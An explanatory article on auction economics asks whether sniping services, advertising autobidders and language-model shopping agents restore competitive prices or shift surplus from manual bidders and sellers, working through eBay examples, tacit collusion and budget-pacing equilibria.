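# Do automated bidding agents restore competitive prices or take surplus from human bidders?

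## What the question asks and how online auctions work

A bidding agent is software that places bids in an auction for a person or a firm. Shoppers on the auction site eBay have used such software since at least 2000, and advertisers use it to buy ad space on web pages. A manual bidder decides on and places each bid without this software, except for the simple agent built into the auction site's bidding form. One claim is that the spread of bidding agents restores competitive prices, and the opposing claim is that it takes surplus from human bidders.

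The claim that agents restore competitive prices assumes that every bidder has one. People forget closing times, hold back in the hope of a bargain, or are asleep when the auction ends. Software does none of this, so every bid reaches its bidder's limit and prices return to the level of open competition. Sellers earn more, and so does a site that takes a share of the price. Users of agents save time but gain no advantage, since their rivals run the same software. Anyone still bidding by hand would find fewer bargains, but would otherwise do about as well as anyone else who entered their true maximum.

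Under the uneven-adoption claim, only some bidders have agents, or good ones. Those bidders win at low prices, often by bidding too late for a person to respond, and manual bidders lose items they would have paid more for. The low prices also reduce the seller's revenue and, through it, the site's. Agent users therefore gain while manual bidders, sellers and the site lose, in proportions the claim leaves open.

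eBay earns more when an item sells for more. Its page for Canadian sellers, *Understanding selling fees*, lists a fee of 13.25% of the sale in most categories as of April 2023, plus $0.30 an order. At that rate, an extra $10 on the price of a watch earns eBay about $1.33.

Economists have recently applied the uneven-adoption claim to AI assistants in general. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. Half the renters got an assistant that could cancel a pre-ticked extra charge. Assisted renters spent $13.7 less per renter-day while the sellers' terms were frozen, and $8.7 of that saving remained once sellers could reprice. A forecast made without language models had put the cost to unassisted renters at $3.6 a day. In the simulation that cost was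 $0.4, with a confidence interval from −$0.6 to $1.3, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the simulated renters opened the fine print on 82.5% of days, far more often than real shoppers do. Rental firms also post their prices, whereas bids determine the price in an auction, so a bidding agent directly affects who wins and what the winner pays.

### Auction formats and the site's proxy

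The highest bidder wins in both second-price and first-price auctions. The winner pays the second-highest bid in a second-price auction and his or her own bid in a first-price auction, which changes how a sensible person or agent should bid.

Suppose the auction is sealed, so nobody sees a rival's bid before the close. Ockenfels and Roth (2002), in *The Timing of Bids in Internet Auctions*, use the example of a collector who would pay at most $100 for an antique coin. Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so the collector's own bid determines only whether they win. Bidding $120 instead of $100 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between those amounts, and then the collector wins but overpays. Bidding $80 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $80 and $100, and then the collector misses a coin they could have bought for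 less than $100. Bidding $100 is therefore what economists call a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

Under the first-price rule, a collector who values an item at $100 and bids the full $100 gains nothing by winning. Bidders therefore "shade", the usual term for bidding below value. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), a study of AI services that compete to answer a user's request, also uses the term. How far to shade depends on the competition. Suppose a bidder with value *v* faces one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 and who bids half of it. A bid of *b* (up to $50) wins with probability *b*/50 and gains *v* − *b* if it wins, so the expected gain is (*v* − *b*) × *b*/50. This is largest when *b* = *v*/2, so bidding half is the best response to a rival who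 also bids half.

In this example the seller's average revenue is $33.33 under either rule, so shading does not by itself leave sellers with less. But the competitive-price claim cannot be taken literally in a first-price auction, because a competent agent there never bids up to its user's limit. Advertising has moved toward first-price auctions. Google switched its ad exchange to them in 2019, and Twitter switched for mobile apps in 2020, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google.

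eBay uses a version of the second-price rule, but in the open. An auction runs for days, often a week, and everyone can see the current price. Bidders need not sit and watch, because eBay supplies proxy bidding: a bidder enters a secret maximum, and the site's software bids just enough to keep that bidder ahead, up to the maximum. The steps are fixed. According to eBay's *Automatic bidding*, the price moves by $0.50 when it stands between $5 and $24.99, and by $2.50 between $100 and $249.99.

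Backus, Blake and colleagues (2015), in *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?*, chart a real eBay auction with an opening price of $4.99 and bid increments of $0.50. The bidders are named here after the colours of their lines in the chart. Lavender entered a maximum of $7, and the price stayed at $4.99. Khaki then entered $6, which raised the price to $6.50 but left Lavender in the lead. Red entered $10 and took the lead at $7.50. Lavender came back with $8.50, which raised the price to $9 but left Red in the lead. With three seconds left, a fourth bidder entered $19.52 and won at $10.50, one increment above Red's maximum.

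Sniping is bidding in the last seconds so that rivals cannot respond. It works on eBay because auctions there have a hard close, meaning they end at a fixed time. Amazon, which once ran auctions, used a soft close, in which a late bid extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without another bid, so Red could have responded.

The closing rule matters because the argument for bidding one's true value at once holds for sealed bids. In an open auction, an early bid can draw a reply, above all from incremental bidders, who raise their bids a little each time a rival takes the lead instead of entering their true maximum at the start. Ockenfels and Roth expected that if sniping became general practice, eBay would gradually turn into a sealed second-price auction, because bidders would hide their bids until it was too late for rivals to respond. Every bidder would then again do best to enter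 his or her true value, and full adoption of sniping would produce roughly the outcome described in the competitive-price claim.

### Surplus, transfers and lost value

A buyer's surplus is the item's value to the buyer minus the price, and a seller's surplus is the price minus the least the seller would accept. In the auction above, if the item was worth exactly $19.52 to the sniper and the seller would have accepted as little as $4.99, the sniper gained $9.02 and the seller gained $5.51 before fees, for a total of $14.53.

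Whether anybody lost depends on the most Red would have paid, which the auction never revealed. If Red's limit was $10, the timing of the last bid harmed no one, because the sniper would have paid $10.50 whenever the bid came. If it was $15, then given time, Red would have pushed the price up to $15.50 and still lost. The late bid doesn't change who gets the item or the total of $14.53, but the sniper keeps $5 that would otherwise have gone to the seller, who would have passed $0.66 of it to eBay at 13.25%. This is a transfer, meaning that one party gains what another loses. Red, the manual bidder, is no worse off in money.

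Suppose instead that Red was willing to pay up to $25. Red should then have won at $20.02, with a surplus of $4.98. The item went to someone who valued it $5.48 less, so $5.48 of value was lost to all parties.

An agent that wins at a low price takes surplus from a manual bidder only if that bidder valued the item more than the agent's user did. Otherwise, the user's savings come from the seller. A study of late bids that counts every disappointed loser as harmed will overstate the harm to losing bidders, and a study that measures only prices will miss the value lost when the item goes to the bidder who valued it less.

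Surplus transfers can be large even when nobody bids badly. *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions* (2026) uses records from Cars and Bids, an online car auction site, to estimate that attracting twice as many serious bidders would move surplus from winners to sellers without changing the value of the allocation.

### The competitive price of a single item

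A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every buyer gets what they most want within their budget and supply equals demand. In our one-item example, Red still values the item at $15, the sniper values it at $19.52, and everyone else values it at less than $12. At $12 two people want the item, so demand exceeds supply. At $21 nobody wants it. Between $15 and $19.52 exactly one person wants it, so any price in that range is a competitive equilibrium.

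In general, the competitive prices for one item run from the second-highest value among the bidders to the highest. A second-price auction with honest bids produces the lowest of these prices, ignoring eBay's small bid increment. The $10.50 that the sniper paid would lie below this range, which is what it means for an agent to push a price below the competitive level.

Competitive prices still leave the winner some surplus. At $15, the sniper would keep $4.52. Even if agents raise every bid to its bidder's limit, only the runner-up's limit sets the price. In a first-price auction, the price can fall outside the competitive range even when everyone bids well. If two bidders with values of $80 and $60 each bid half their value, the price is $40, although such auctions bring in the same revenue on average in the example above.

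### Why a budget is not a value

A looser version of the competitive-price claim is that agents make bids "rise to everyone's budget". This confuses a buyer's budget, which is what they can spend, with their value, which is what the item is worth to them.

Suppose a student values a camera lens at $300 but has only $120, while a dentist values it at $150 and has $2,000 to spend. Each will bid at most the smaller of their value and their budget, so the student stops at $120 and the dentist at $150. The dentist gets the lens, at a competitive price between those limits. If agents bid up to budgets instead, the dentist's agent would offer $2,000 for a lens the dentist values at $150, and bidders would soon stop using such agents. A competitive price does not guarantee the highest total value when budgets limit bids. Here the dentist gets the lens even though the student values it twice as much.

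In advertising the gap is wider still, because one budget covers a day or more of auctions and no single bid is close to it. Aggarwal and colleagues give each advertiser a separate value for every auction and a single budget that caps total payments. The agent has to spread the budget across the auctions, which it can do by scaling down all its bids by one factor (budget pacing). They also distinguish advertisers who maximize surplus (value minus payment) from those who maximize value alone, subject to a limit on total spending or a minimum average return. An agent with the second goal will buy a click that costs more than it brings in, provided cheaper clicks keep the average within the target, so its bids are a poor guide to what any one ad is worth to the advertiser.

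### Four kinds of agent and who supplies them

The site's own proxy is the oldest and simplest bidding agent. It helps the buyer by keeping the winning price one increment above the highest rival maximum, but it bids as soon as the buyer enters a maximum and cannot be set to bid later. *When Snipers Become Predators* describes such agents as closer to the seller's interest, since the auctioneer supplies them and eBay's revenue rises with the selling price.

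Third-party sniping services bid on the buyer's behalf. The user sets a maximum, and the service enters it in the auction's last seconds. eSnipe's *How much do you bid for me?* gives an example in which the displayed high bid is $20, the hidden maximum is $22, and a last-second bid of $90 wins at $23. (Under the bid increments on eBay's Canadian site, the price would be $22.50.) The service still relies on eBay's proxy bidding and changes only the time at which the maximum is entered. Some sniping programs run on the user's own computer, while others collect many users' maximums on one server. *When Snipers Become Predators* warns that the operator of such a server could use this information against sellers.

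An autobidder is an agent that bids for an advertiser. The advertiser sets a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $20 per sale, and the agent sets a bid for each ad opportunity. Third parties supply some of these agents, but advertising platforms supply many themselves. A platform that supplies an agent bids for the buyer in an auction that the platform also runs and earns money from.

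The newest kind is the language-model shopping agent, which AI companies supply to act for the shopper. It takes instructions in ordinary language, searches shops, and in some cases pays. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) names Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and the invite-only Instinct, and reports that millions of people use such agents. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026) describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, introduced on 13 November 2026, which lets the agent pay once the user has confirmed the purchase.

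Sites differ in whether they admit these agents. eBay's user agreement had long barred "automated means" of access without its permission, and Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* reports that the new wording adds "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots". The change took effect on 20 February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*. In November, Muse lost access to eBay's listings, at least intermittently. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, reports eBay's reply that it has no blanket ban and permits some agent-assisted browsing. Amazon blocks all outside agents, while the shop platform Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to them. A site that admits only the agents it approves can keep adoption partial for as long as it chooses.

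An agent that acts only in its user's interest may still have to bid through a platform that someone else controls. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (2026) models a platform that passes bids to a seller and can hide some of them and insert its own to increase its revenue.

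## Theory for a single auction: some bidders automated, then all

Three people want the same camera. A values it at $100, B at $90 and C at $60, so any price from $90 to $100 is competitive. They bid in a second-price auction with a hard close and an opening price of $10. For simplicity, the winner pays exactly the second-highest bid, without the increment that eBay adds. Anyone bidding by hand is an incremental bidder, who raises their bid a dollar at a time and stops once they take the lead.

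If everyone has time to respond, C drops out at $60 and B at $90. A wins, pays $90 and has a surplus of $10.

Now A gets a sniping agent and sets it to bid $100 in the last seconds. Until then, B and C see only each other's bids. C gives up at $60, and B stops after taking the lead at $61. The agent then bids, and A wins the camera for $61. A's surplus rises to $39, and the seller receives $29 less. B would have lost anyway but may still feel cheated, and Backus and colleagues found that newcomers who lose this way are less likely to return to the site.

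If B has the only agent, A outbids C, leads at $61 and stops bidding. B's agent then bids $90 too late for A to respond, and B wins at $61. B gains $29, A loses $10 of surplus, and the seller again loses $29. Total value falls by $10 because B values the camera $10 less than A does.

When both A and B have agents, neither shows a bid until the end. Their bids arrive at the same time, as in a sealed-bid auction, and A wins at $90 whatever C does.

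| Who snipes | Winner | Price | A's surplus | B's surplus | Camera's value to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | $90 | $10 | $0 | $100 |
| Only A | A | $61 | $39 | $0 | $100 |
| Only B | B | $61 | $0 | $29 | $90 |
| All three | A | $90 | $10 | $0 | $100 |

Full adoption brings the price back to $90, B's limit, so the competitive-price claim is right about this auction. The claim can still overstate the seller's gain, because the seller also gets $90 when neither A nor B has an agent. Full adoption raises revenue only when manual bidding would have left the price below B's limit, for instance because B missed the close or someone else had an agent.

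As adoption rises to 100%, revenue falls and then recovers. Suppose each bidder independently has an agent with the same probability. The price drops to about $61 whenever exactly one of A and B has an agent. At 10% adoption, this happens in 18% of auctions and the average price is about $84.80. At 50%, it happens in half of auctions and the average price is at its lowest, about $75.50. At 90%, the average is back to about $84.80.

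The seller bears most of this cost. At 50% adoption the seller loses an average of $14.50 an auction, of which eBay would bear $1.92 through its 13.25% fee. A loses $10 when only B has an agent, which averages $2.50 an auction. The split depends on the bidders' values, because the seller's loss is the gap between B's value and C's, and A's loss is the gap between A's value and B's. If A valued the camera at $150, A would lose $60 to B's agent, twice the seller's loss.

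If bidders' values are spread evenly at random over some range, the average gap between each value and the next is the same. When only the second-highest bidder has an agent, the seller and the highest bidder lose equal amounts on average. When only the highest bidder has one, the seller loses the same average amount and no other bidder loses anything. Over the two cases combined, the seller bears two-thirds of the losses.

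### Who is at risk, and who is not

A loses in the third row of the table because A bids a dollar at a time. If A had entered $100 on the first day, A would still have won and paid $90, whether B bid $90 that day or at the last minute. B would have gained nothing by sniping, and the seller would have lost nothing. Sniping agents can hurt only bidders who hold back part of their maximum.

Ely and Hossain (2006) prove a general version of this in *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*. In their model, bidders arrive one after another, and each bids their true value if it is above the current price. An additional bidder then earns the same on average whether they bid on the first day or in the last seconds.

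Their proof also shows how auction records can mislead. Suppose A enters $100 at the start and B then enters $90. C, who would bid $60, finds the price at $90 and cannot bid, so the record shows only one rival to A. If A waits, C may arrive in time to bid, in which case the record shows two rivals, though A still pays $90. A researcher who compares auctions with equal numbers of visible bidders will therefore conclude that sniping saves money, even where it saves nothing. Rogers, David and colleagues, in *The Effects of Proxy Bidding and Minimum Bid Increments within eBay Auctions*, calculate that when 40 people would like to bid, fewer than eight on average find the price still low enough to do so, which leaves most of them out of the record.

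### Why incremental bidders adopt agents

A earns more surplus with an agent than by bidding by hand in small steps, whether or not B has an agent. If B bids by hand, the agent raises A's surplus from $10 to $39. If B has an agent, A gets nothing by hand and $10 with an agent.

B has less reason than A to use an agent, which is worth $29 to B while A bids by hand but nothing once A has one too. If the three met only once and knew each other's values, A might be the only one to adopt an agent, and the price would stay at $61. But B doesn't know in advance who has the highest value, and over a run of auctions it will sometimes be B. An agent is therefore profitable on average for anyone who would otherwise bid incrementally. Once everyone has adopted one for this reason, A is back to a surplus of $10 and B to nothing, less whatever their agents cost.

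A bidder who would otherwise enter a true maximum at the start needs no agent for protection. For this bidder, an agent only adds the chance to win at a low price before an incremental bidder can respond, a gain that Ely and Hossain estimated at about 18 cents a DVD in their own eBay bidding.

Ockenfels and Roth give an example from June 2001 of how bidding early can raise the price the winner pays. The eventual winner entered a maximum about three hours before the close, when the price stood near $20,000. A rival appeared with five minutes left and bid $25,095. When that was not enough, the rival raised the bid twice but never took the lead. The winner would probably have saved more than $2,000 by bidding after the rival, too late for the rival to respond.

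They also describe snipers bidding against each other in late 2000, when eSnipe was itself auctioned on eBay. The last three bids came in the final minute, and the price went from $25,300 to $35,877.77.

Sniping is still not best against every rival. Ockenfels and Roth (2006), in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions*, prove that an eBay-style auction has no dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever rivals do, even for bidders who know exactly what the item is worth to them. For example, a rival might open at $10 and stay quiet while leading, but jump to $200 if anyone takes the lead. A can beat this rival only with a bid that comes too late to answer. Against a rival who never bids, A gains nothing by waiting and runs a small risk that a late bid fails to register, so A should bid early.

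### When late bids fail to register

When this research began, late bids carried a considerable risk of failure. According to Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, eSnipe reported that 4.5% of its bids failed in September 2000. A survey of people who bid late, mostly by hand, put the risk at about 20%, including times when they were not at a computer when the auction closed.

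Against incremental bidders, sniping can earn more than bidding early even if late bids often fail. If one late bid in ten fails, A earns $35.10 on average by using a sniping agent against two manual rivals, compared with $10 for bidding early. The agent would have to fail about three times in four before A did better by bidding early. B should snipe however unreliable the agent is, because bidding early earns B nothing.

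Ockenfels and Roth's model centres on a stranger effect of failed bids, which arises when everyone snipes. In an example without C, the opening price is still $10 and each late bid has a one-in-ten chance of failing. A and B each plan to wait until the last moment and then bid their true value. If one bids early, the other immediately bids his or her true value, which raises the price to $90.

If both stick to the plan, both bids register 81% of the time and A wins at $90. In 18% of auctions only one bid registers, equally often A's or B's, and that bidder gets the camera for $10. In the remaining 1% neither bid registers and the camera doesn't sell. The seller's average revenue is 0.81 × $90 + 0.18 × $10 = $74.70, instead of the $90 that early bidding would bring.

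A now expects a surplus of $16.20 instead of $10, and B expects $7.20 instead of nothing. The other $1.90 of the seller's loss is value that disappears when B gets the camera or nobody does. Neither bidder can gain by bidding early, because an early bid sets off the price war, which returns A's surplus to $10 and B's to zero. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the bidders keep the price down without any agreement, each expecting the other to retaliate.

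Ockenfels and Roth prove the result for two bidders with identical values, and Ariely and colleagues extend it to bidders with different values. In their version, values lie between $6 and $10, the opening price is $1 and late bids fail 20% of the time. For every pair of values in that range, waiting is at least as good for both bidders as an early price war.

This is the most serious theoretical objection to the idea that universal sniping restores competitive prices. It is weaker when late bids fail less often or more bidders snipe. If A and B face the 4.5% failure rate that eSnipe reported in 2000, average revenue is $82.94. Ely and Hossain used a commercial sniping service in 2004, and only two of their 272 late bids failed. At that rate, average revenue is $88.83, close to the competitive price. If C also snipes, at the original 10% failure rate, average revenue rises from $74.70 to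 $82.89.

The failures also have to be independent. *When Snipers Become Predators* raises the possibility that many agents set to bid in the same second could clog the server, so that none of their bids registers. That would hurt the seller without benefiting the bidders. If A's and B's late bids failed together one time in ten and never separately, A would expect $9 from waiting and $10 from bidding early, and the collusion would collapse.

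Tests of behaviour also favour the simpler explanation, that people snipe to beat incremental bidders. Ariely and colleagues ran two versions of a hard-close auction in a laboratory, one in which a fifth of late bids failed and one in which none did. Tacit collusion depends on some late bids failing, so colluding bidders would snipe more in the first version, while people trying to beat incremental bidders would snipe more in the second. By the eighteenth auction, about 80% of bidders bid late when late bids always registered, compared with about 50% when some failed. Ely and Hossain tested for collusion on eBay by bidding early in some auctions and late in others. If their rivals had been colluding, an early bid would have set off early bidding and a late one would have left everyone waiting. They found no significant difference in how many rivals sniped.

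Ambrus, Burns and Ishii (2013), in *Gradual Bidding in eBay-like Auctions*, raise a different objection, that the model treats the last moment as a single instant. In their version, time runs continuously and bidders get chances to bid only at random moments, so each sniper wants to bid slightly before the others and the arrangement breaks down.

But they find another form of tacit collusion in its place, through incremental bidding. Two bidders value an item equally and check on the auction at random times. Whoever checks in raises the price by just enough to lead. Bidding more, but still less than the item's full value, would raise the price faster without improving the chance of winning, since the other bidder would top it at the next visit. Both therefore raise the price in small steps, and the last to check in wins at a low price. The seller's revenue can be a small fraction of what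 a sealed second-price auction would bring, even with 15 bidders.

If incremental bidders behave like this, the price was already below $90 before anyone had an agent. An agent that is certain to bid at the close doesn't depend on chance visits. Once both leading bidders had one, neither would have a reason to keep the price down, and full adoption would raise revenue above its manual level, much as the competitive-price claim predicts. But Ockenfels and Roth's records of 308 eBay auctions from October 2000 suggest that incremental bidders are more likely inexperienced than skilled at colluding. People who bid more than once had an average feedback score (roughly, the number of ratings from past trades) of 61, against 92 for people who bid once.

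Under a soft close, A's agent gains nothing, because B can answer its late bid and the price climbs to $90. Ockenfels and Roth show, by working backward from the last possible extension, that collusion through failed bids also stops working. There must be a last extension, because each bid must raise the price and nobody bids above value. In that extension everyone bids early, while bids are certain to register. Bidders who expect this gain nothing by waiting in the extension before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage back to the start of the auction.

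Language models respond to the closing rule in the same way. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models no special training, told them only to maximize expected profit, and had them bid in a simulated eBay. The models placed 63% of decisive bids in the last period under a hard close and 7% under a soft one.

### Bid increments and the first sniper

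eBay's bid increment adds a little to the winner's price and blocks any new bid that doesn't beat the current price by at least one step. Rogers and colleagues show that this makes the order in which bids arrive matter, even when all bidders enter their true maximum.

In one example, the auction opens at $1.99 and the increment is $0.25. One bidder enters $3.50, and the price stays at $1.99. Another enters $3.40, which raises the price to $3.50. Then someone arrives who would pay $3.60 but can't bid, because the lowest bid eBay accepts is now $3.75. If the auction closed at that point, the item would go to a bidder who valued it less.

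This couldn't happen to A in the camera auction, because B and C can't push the price close to $100. It takes several bidders with similar limits. In a simulation with 20 such bidders, Rogers and colleagues found that those who bid early won more than their share and those who bid last won less. Timing barely changed the seller's revenue but had a large effect on the winner's expected profit.

Rogers and colleagues conclude that a sniper should "snipe before the snipers", bidding too late for incremental bidders to respond but earlier than the other agents. Sniping services at the time sold later bids instead. AuctionStealer, for example, placed bids ten seconds before the close for free and charged to place them three seconds before it. In an auction full of snipers with similar limits, its paying customers got the worse bidding time.

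Bid increments also change the price that full adoption restores. Suppose two bidders each enter their true value, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. By Rogers and colleagues' formula, a $1 increment raises the seller's average revenue from $33.33 to $34.31. Revenue in this example peaks at $44.79 with a $25 increment, because larger increments shut out too many bids. If the same two people bid by hand, one increment at a time, a $25 increment lowers revenue to $31.25. At the increments eBay uses, these effects are about a dollar.

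### A sealed auction in all but name

*When Snipers Become Predators* predicts, as Ockenfels and Roth do, that widespread sniping would in effect turn eBay's auctions into sealed-bid auctions. Agents elsewhere would do the bidding, and eBay's site would become little more than a search engine. The article advises eBay to adopt the sealed second-price format officially.

Ockenfels and Roth suggest that eBay could accept late bids in advance and count them all together just after the close. Every bid would register, so tacit collusion through failed bids would disappear. No late bid would arrive before another, so the first sniper would lose the advantage that increments give. A would get the camera for $90. Ockenfels and Roth add that eBay and its sellers might not want this, because bidders may be willing to pay more when they can see what others think an item is worth.

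### When bidders learn from each other's bids

A, B and C knew what the camera was worth to them before they started bidding, but many buyers of antiques do not know this about the items they bid on. Ockenfels and Roth give the example of an old coin that may be genuine or a worthless fake. A dealer can tell which it is and would pay $100 for a genuine one. An amateur would pay $110 for a genuine one but cannot tell whether the coin is a fake.

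Suppose the opening price is $10, three such coins in four are fakes, and one late bid in ten fails. If the dealer bids early, the amateur concludes that the coin is genuine and outbids the dealer, paying $100 for a surplus of $10. If the dealer bids in the last seconds, the amateur has to decide whether to bid without knowing if the coin is genuine. An early bid of $110 would win every fake for $10, and every genuine coin for $100 when the dealer's bid registers or $10 when it fails. That would lose the amateur an average of $2.75 an auction, so the amateur doesn't bid, and the dealer usually gets a genuine coin for $10.

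Compared with the early bid, the dealer gains $90, the seller loses $90, and the amateur loses $10. As in the camera auction, most of the gain comes from the seller. The remedies that worked for the camera fail here. The amateur cannot enter a true maximum at the start, because the right maximum depends on something only the dealer knows. A sniping agent doesn't help either, because it controls only when the amateur bids and cannot judge the coin. If both bidders have agents, the dealer still wins for $10, so full adoption does not restore the competitive price.

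Under a soft close the dealer never wins such a coin, because the amateur takes any bid from the dealer as a reason to bid higher. This could benefit the amateur and the seller if the dealer kept bidding, but a dealer who expects to lose every time has little reason to bid. Without the dealer's bid, the amateur is back to guessing.

It is hard to establish how often experts snipe for this reason. Ockenfels and Roth point to an eBay antique that drew a single bid, five seconds before the close, from an account with the email address of a historical museum in Niagara Falls. In their sample of eBay auctions from 1999 and 2000, 59% of antiques auctions had a bid in the last five minutes, against 40% of computer auctions, which is consistent with experts hiding what they knew. In a sample they collected in October 2000, the two categories did not differ significantly. They suggest that a new eBay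 area for art dealers and auction houses may have drawn the experts away.

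## Theory for many auctions with budgets: when agents reach a competitive equilibrium

In a single second-price auction, an advertiser's best bid is the full value of the ad. But when one budget has to pay for thousands of auctions, bidding full value every time can waste money. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an advertiser who values each ad at $5 and has $10 to spend. An agent that bids $5 wins the first six auctions and runs out of money, for a surplus of $20. An agent that bids $2 avoids the most expensive auctions and wins seven for the same $10, for a surplus of $25.

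Budget pacing lowers bids by multiplying the advertiser's value for each ad by the same factor, called a pacing multiplier, which lies between 0 and 1. If an ad is worth *v* to the advertiser and the multiplier is *α*, the agent bids *α* × *v*.

One advertiser's best multiplier depends on everyone else's. In a companion paper, Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2019), in *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets*, define when a whole market of such agents is in balance. Four conditions have to hold:

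- The price of each ad is the highest scaled bid, and only advertisers who bid that much get it. If several tie, they can split the ad, which makes sense when "an ad" stands for thousands of showings.
- Every ad with a positive price sells completely.
- No advertiser spends more than their budget.
- An advertiser with money left over has a multiplier of 1.

The last condition means that an agent may hold bids down to make the budget last, but never to hunt for a bargain.

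### One hundred ad slots and two budgets

Suppose a site sells 100 identical ad slots in first-price auctions to two advertisers. A values each slot at $1.00 and has a budget of $60. B values each slot at $0.80 and has a budget of $40.

In equilibrium both agents bid $0.80, so A's multiplier is 0.8 and B's is 1. A spends its $60 on 75 slots. B buys the other 25 for $20 and keeps its remaining $20. The seller receives $80, although the two budgets add up to $100. A has a surplus of $15 and B has none.

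No other price works. If A bid $0.81, A would win all 100 slots and owe $81. If both bid $0.75, their combined $100 could pay for 133 slots. At least one of them would then have money left while still scaling down its bids, which the fourth condition rules out.

If B's budget is cut to $10, both agents bid $0.70. A buys about 86 slots and B about 14, and both spend their full budgets, so the seller receives $70. A's surplus rises to $25.71, and B's is now $1.43.

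### Why the outcome is competitive

With pacing, every buyer gets the best purchases their budget allows at the going prices. An advertiser with multiplier *α* pays *α* times its value *v* for each ad it wins, so it gets 1/*α* dollars of value per dollar spent. In the first version of the example, A's multiplier is 0.8, so A gets $1.25 per dollar. No ad can offer A more, because A's own bid keeps every price at or above 0.8 of A's value. An advertiser who pays full value gets $1.00 per dollar and has no reason to spend any leftover budget.

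Conitzer and colleagues prove that every first-price pacing equilibrium is a competitive equilibrium of this kind, in which each buyer gets the same value per dollar on everything they buy. They also prove that an equilibrium always exists and that its prices, revenue and bidder surpluses are unique, though who gets a tied ad can vary. To show this, they take any two sets of multipliers that keep everyone within budget and give each advertiser the higher of their two multipliers. Each advertiser then bids as they did in one of the original sets, against rivals who bid at least as much as they did there, so they win no more and stay within budget. Repeating this leads to one highest set of multipliers, which is the equilibrium and earns the seller more revenue than any other set that respects the budgets.

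In this equilibrium, adding a bidder or increasing a bidder's budget never lowers the seller's revenue, and each extra dollar of budget raises revenue by at most a dollar. For example, when B's budget grows from $10 to $40, revenue rises by $10.

However, better information about what ads are worth can lower the seller's revenue. In one of their examples, an advertiser has $10 and values one ad at $10 and another at $5. A rival with $5 values only the second ad, at $5. Each buys one ad, and the seller gets $15. If the first advertiser discovers that the second ad is also worth $10, bidding full value on both would exceed its budget, so its agent halves both bids. Each advertiser still buys the same ad, but the seller now gets $10.

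Advertising platforms often supply the bidding agents and run the auction, so it matters whether they can profit by cheating. Conitzer and colleagues show that a seller in a first-price pacing market can't gain by entering fake bidders, but can gain by lying to one advertiser about another's bid. Suppose an advertiser has a $2 budget and values each of two ads at $2, while a rival values the second ad at $1. In equilibrium, the advertiser buys both ads for $1 each, and the platform collects $2. If the platform told the advertiser that someone had bid $3 for the second ad, it could charge the advertiser $2 for the first ad and sell the second to the rival for $1, collecting $3 in total.

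### When bids do rise to budgets

The claim that bids rise to everyone's budget does not fit the 100-slot example. Total spending reaches the combined budgets there, but only when money is scarce. B's budget adds to revenue dollar for dollar until it reaches $20, when the price is $0.80 and B gains nothing by buying more. For identical ads, combined spending equals combined budgets only if the combined budget per ad is at most the lowest value any advertiser puts on an ad. Even then, bids stay at or below value, as in the example with the smaller budget, where they are $0.70.

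The claim is literally true of value maximizers, agents that buy as many slots as their budgets allow and place no value on leftover money. If both advertisers use such agents and set no limit besides the budget, multipliers can exceed 1. The price rises to $1.00, A buys 60 slots, B buys 40, and the seller receives the full $100. B's agent pays $40 for slots worth $32.

*Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2024) treats ad markets with such agents as Fisher markets, an old economic model in which buyers have fixed budgets and no other use for their money. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) describes the match between the two as exact. In a Fisher market every budget is spent and the outcome is a competitive equilibrium by definition, but it is competitive with respect to the goals the agents were given.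 If we value the slots at what they are worth to the two advertisers, the seller gains $20 compared with the first version, A loses $15 and B loses $8. Total surplus falls by $3 because B now gets slots that A valued more.

B can undo this by also giving its agent a limit on average cost. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, point out that in a first-price pacing equilibrium such a limit works exactly like a cap on each bid. If B asks for an average cost of at most $0.80 a slot, the price returns to $0.80 and revenue to $80. In this model, whether agents overpay therefore depends more on whether advertisers set a limit besides the budget than on how many advertisers use agents.

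### The assumption that agents do not shade

Sensible bidders in a first-price auction bid less than the item is worth to them, but pacing agents lower their bids only to stay within budget. If A's budget were $200 instead of $60, A's agent would bid $1.00 for every slot, win them all and pay $100, although $0.81 would have beaten B. Any price from $0.80 to $1.00 would be competitive here, and the agent pays the highest.

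So the pacing equilibrium describes what happens if every agent follows the rule, but it doesn't show that each advertiser would want its agent to do so. In *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*, Afiouni and Kroer (2026) state that pacing in first-price auctions is a market equilibrium but not a set of best responses. In simulations by Conitzer and colleagues, first-price pacing never brought the seller less revenue than second-price pacing. Revenue was the same in about three-quarters of the markets and almost never more than 1.5 times as high. But they don't claim that this would hold if bidders behaved fully strategically. With one item and large budgets, the two markets are ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, which bring in the same average revenue under the usual assumptions.

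They also simulated how much an advertiser would gain by breaking the rule while everyone else kept to it, in markets with two to eight bidders and four to fourteen ads. When the advertiser could change only its single multiplier, the gain was usually near zero once there were six bidders. When it could set every bid separately, the gain was sometimes large, though it shrank as competition grew. Advertisers with looser budgets had more to gain. Nearly all the simulated bidders had tight budgets, so the results make pacing look somewhat better than it would if budgets were looser.

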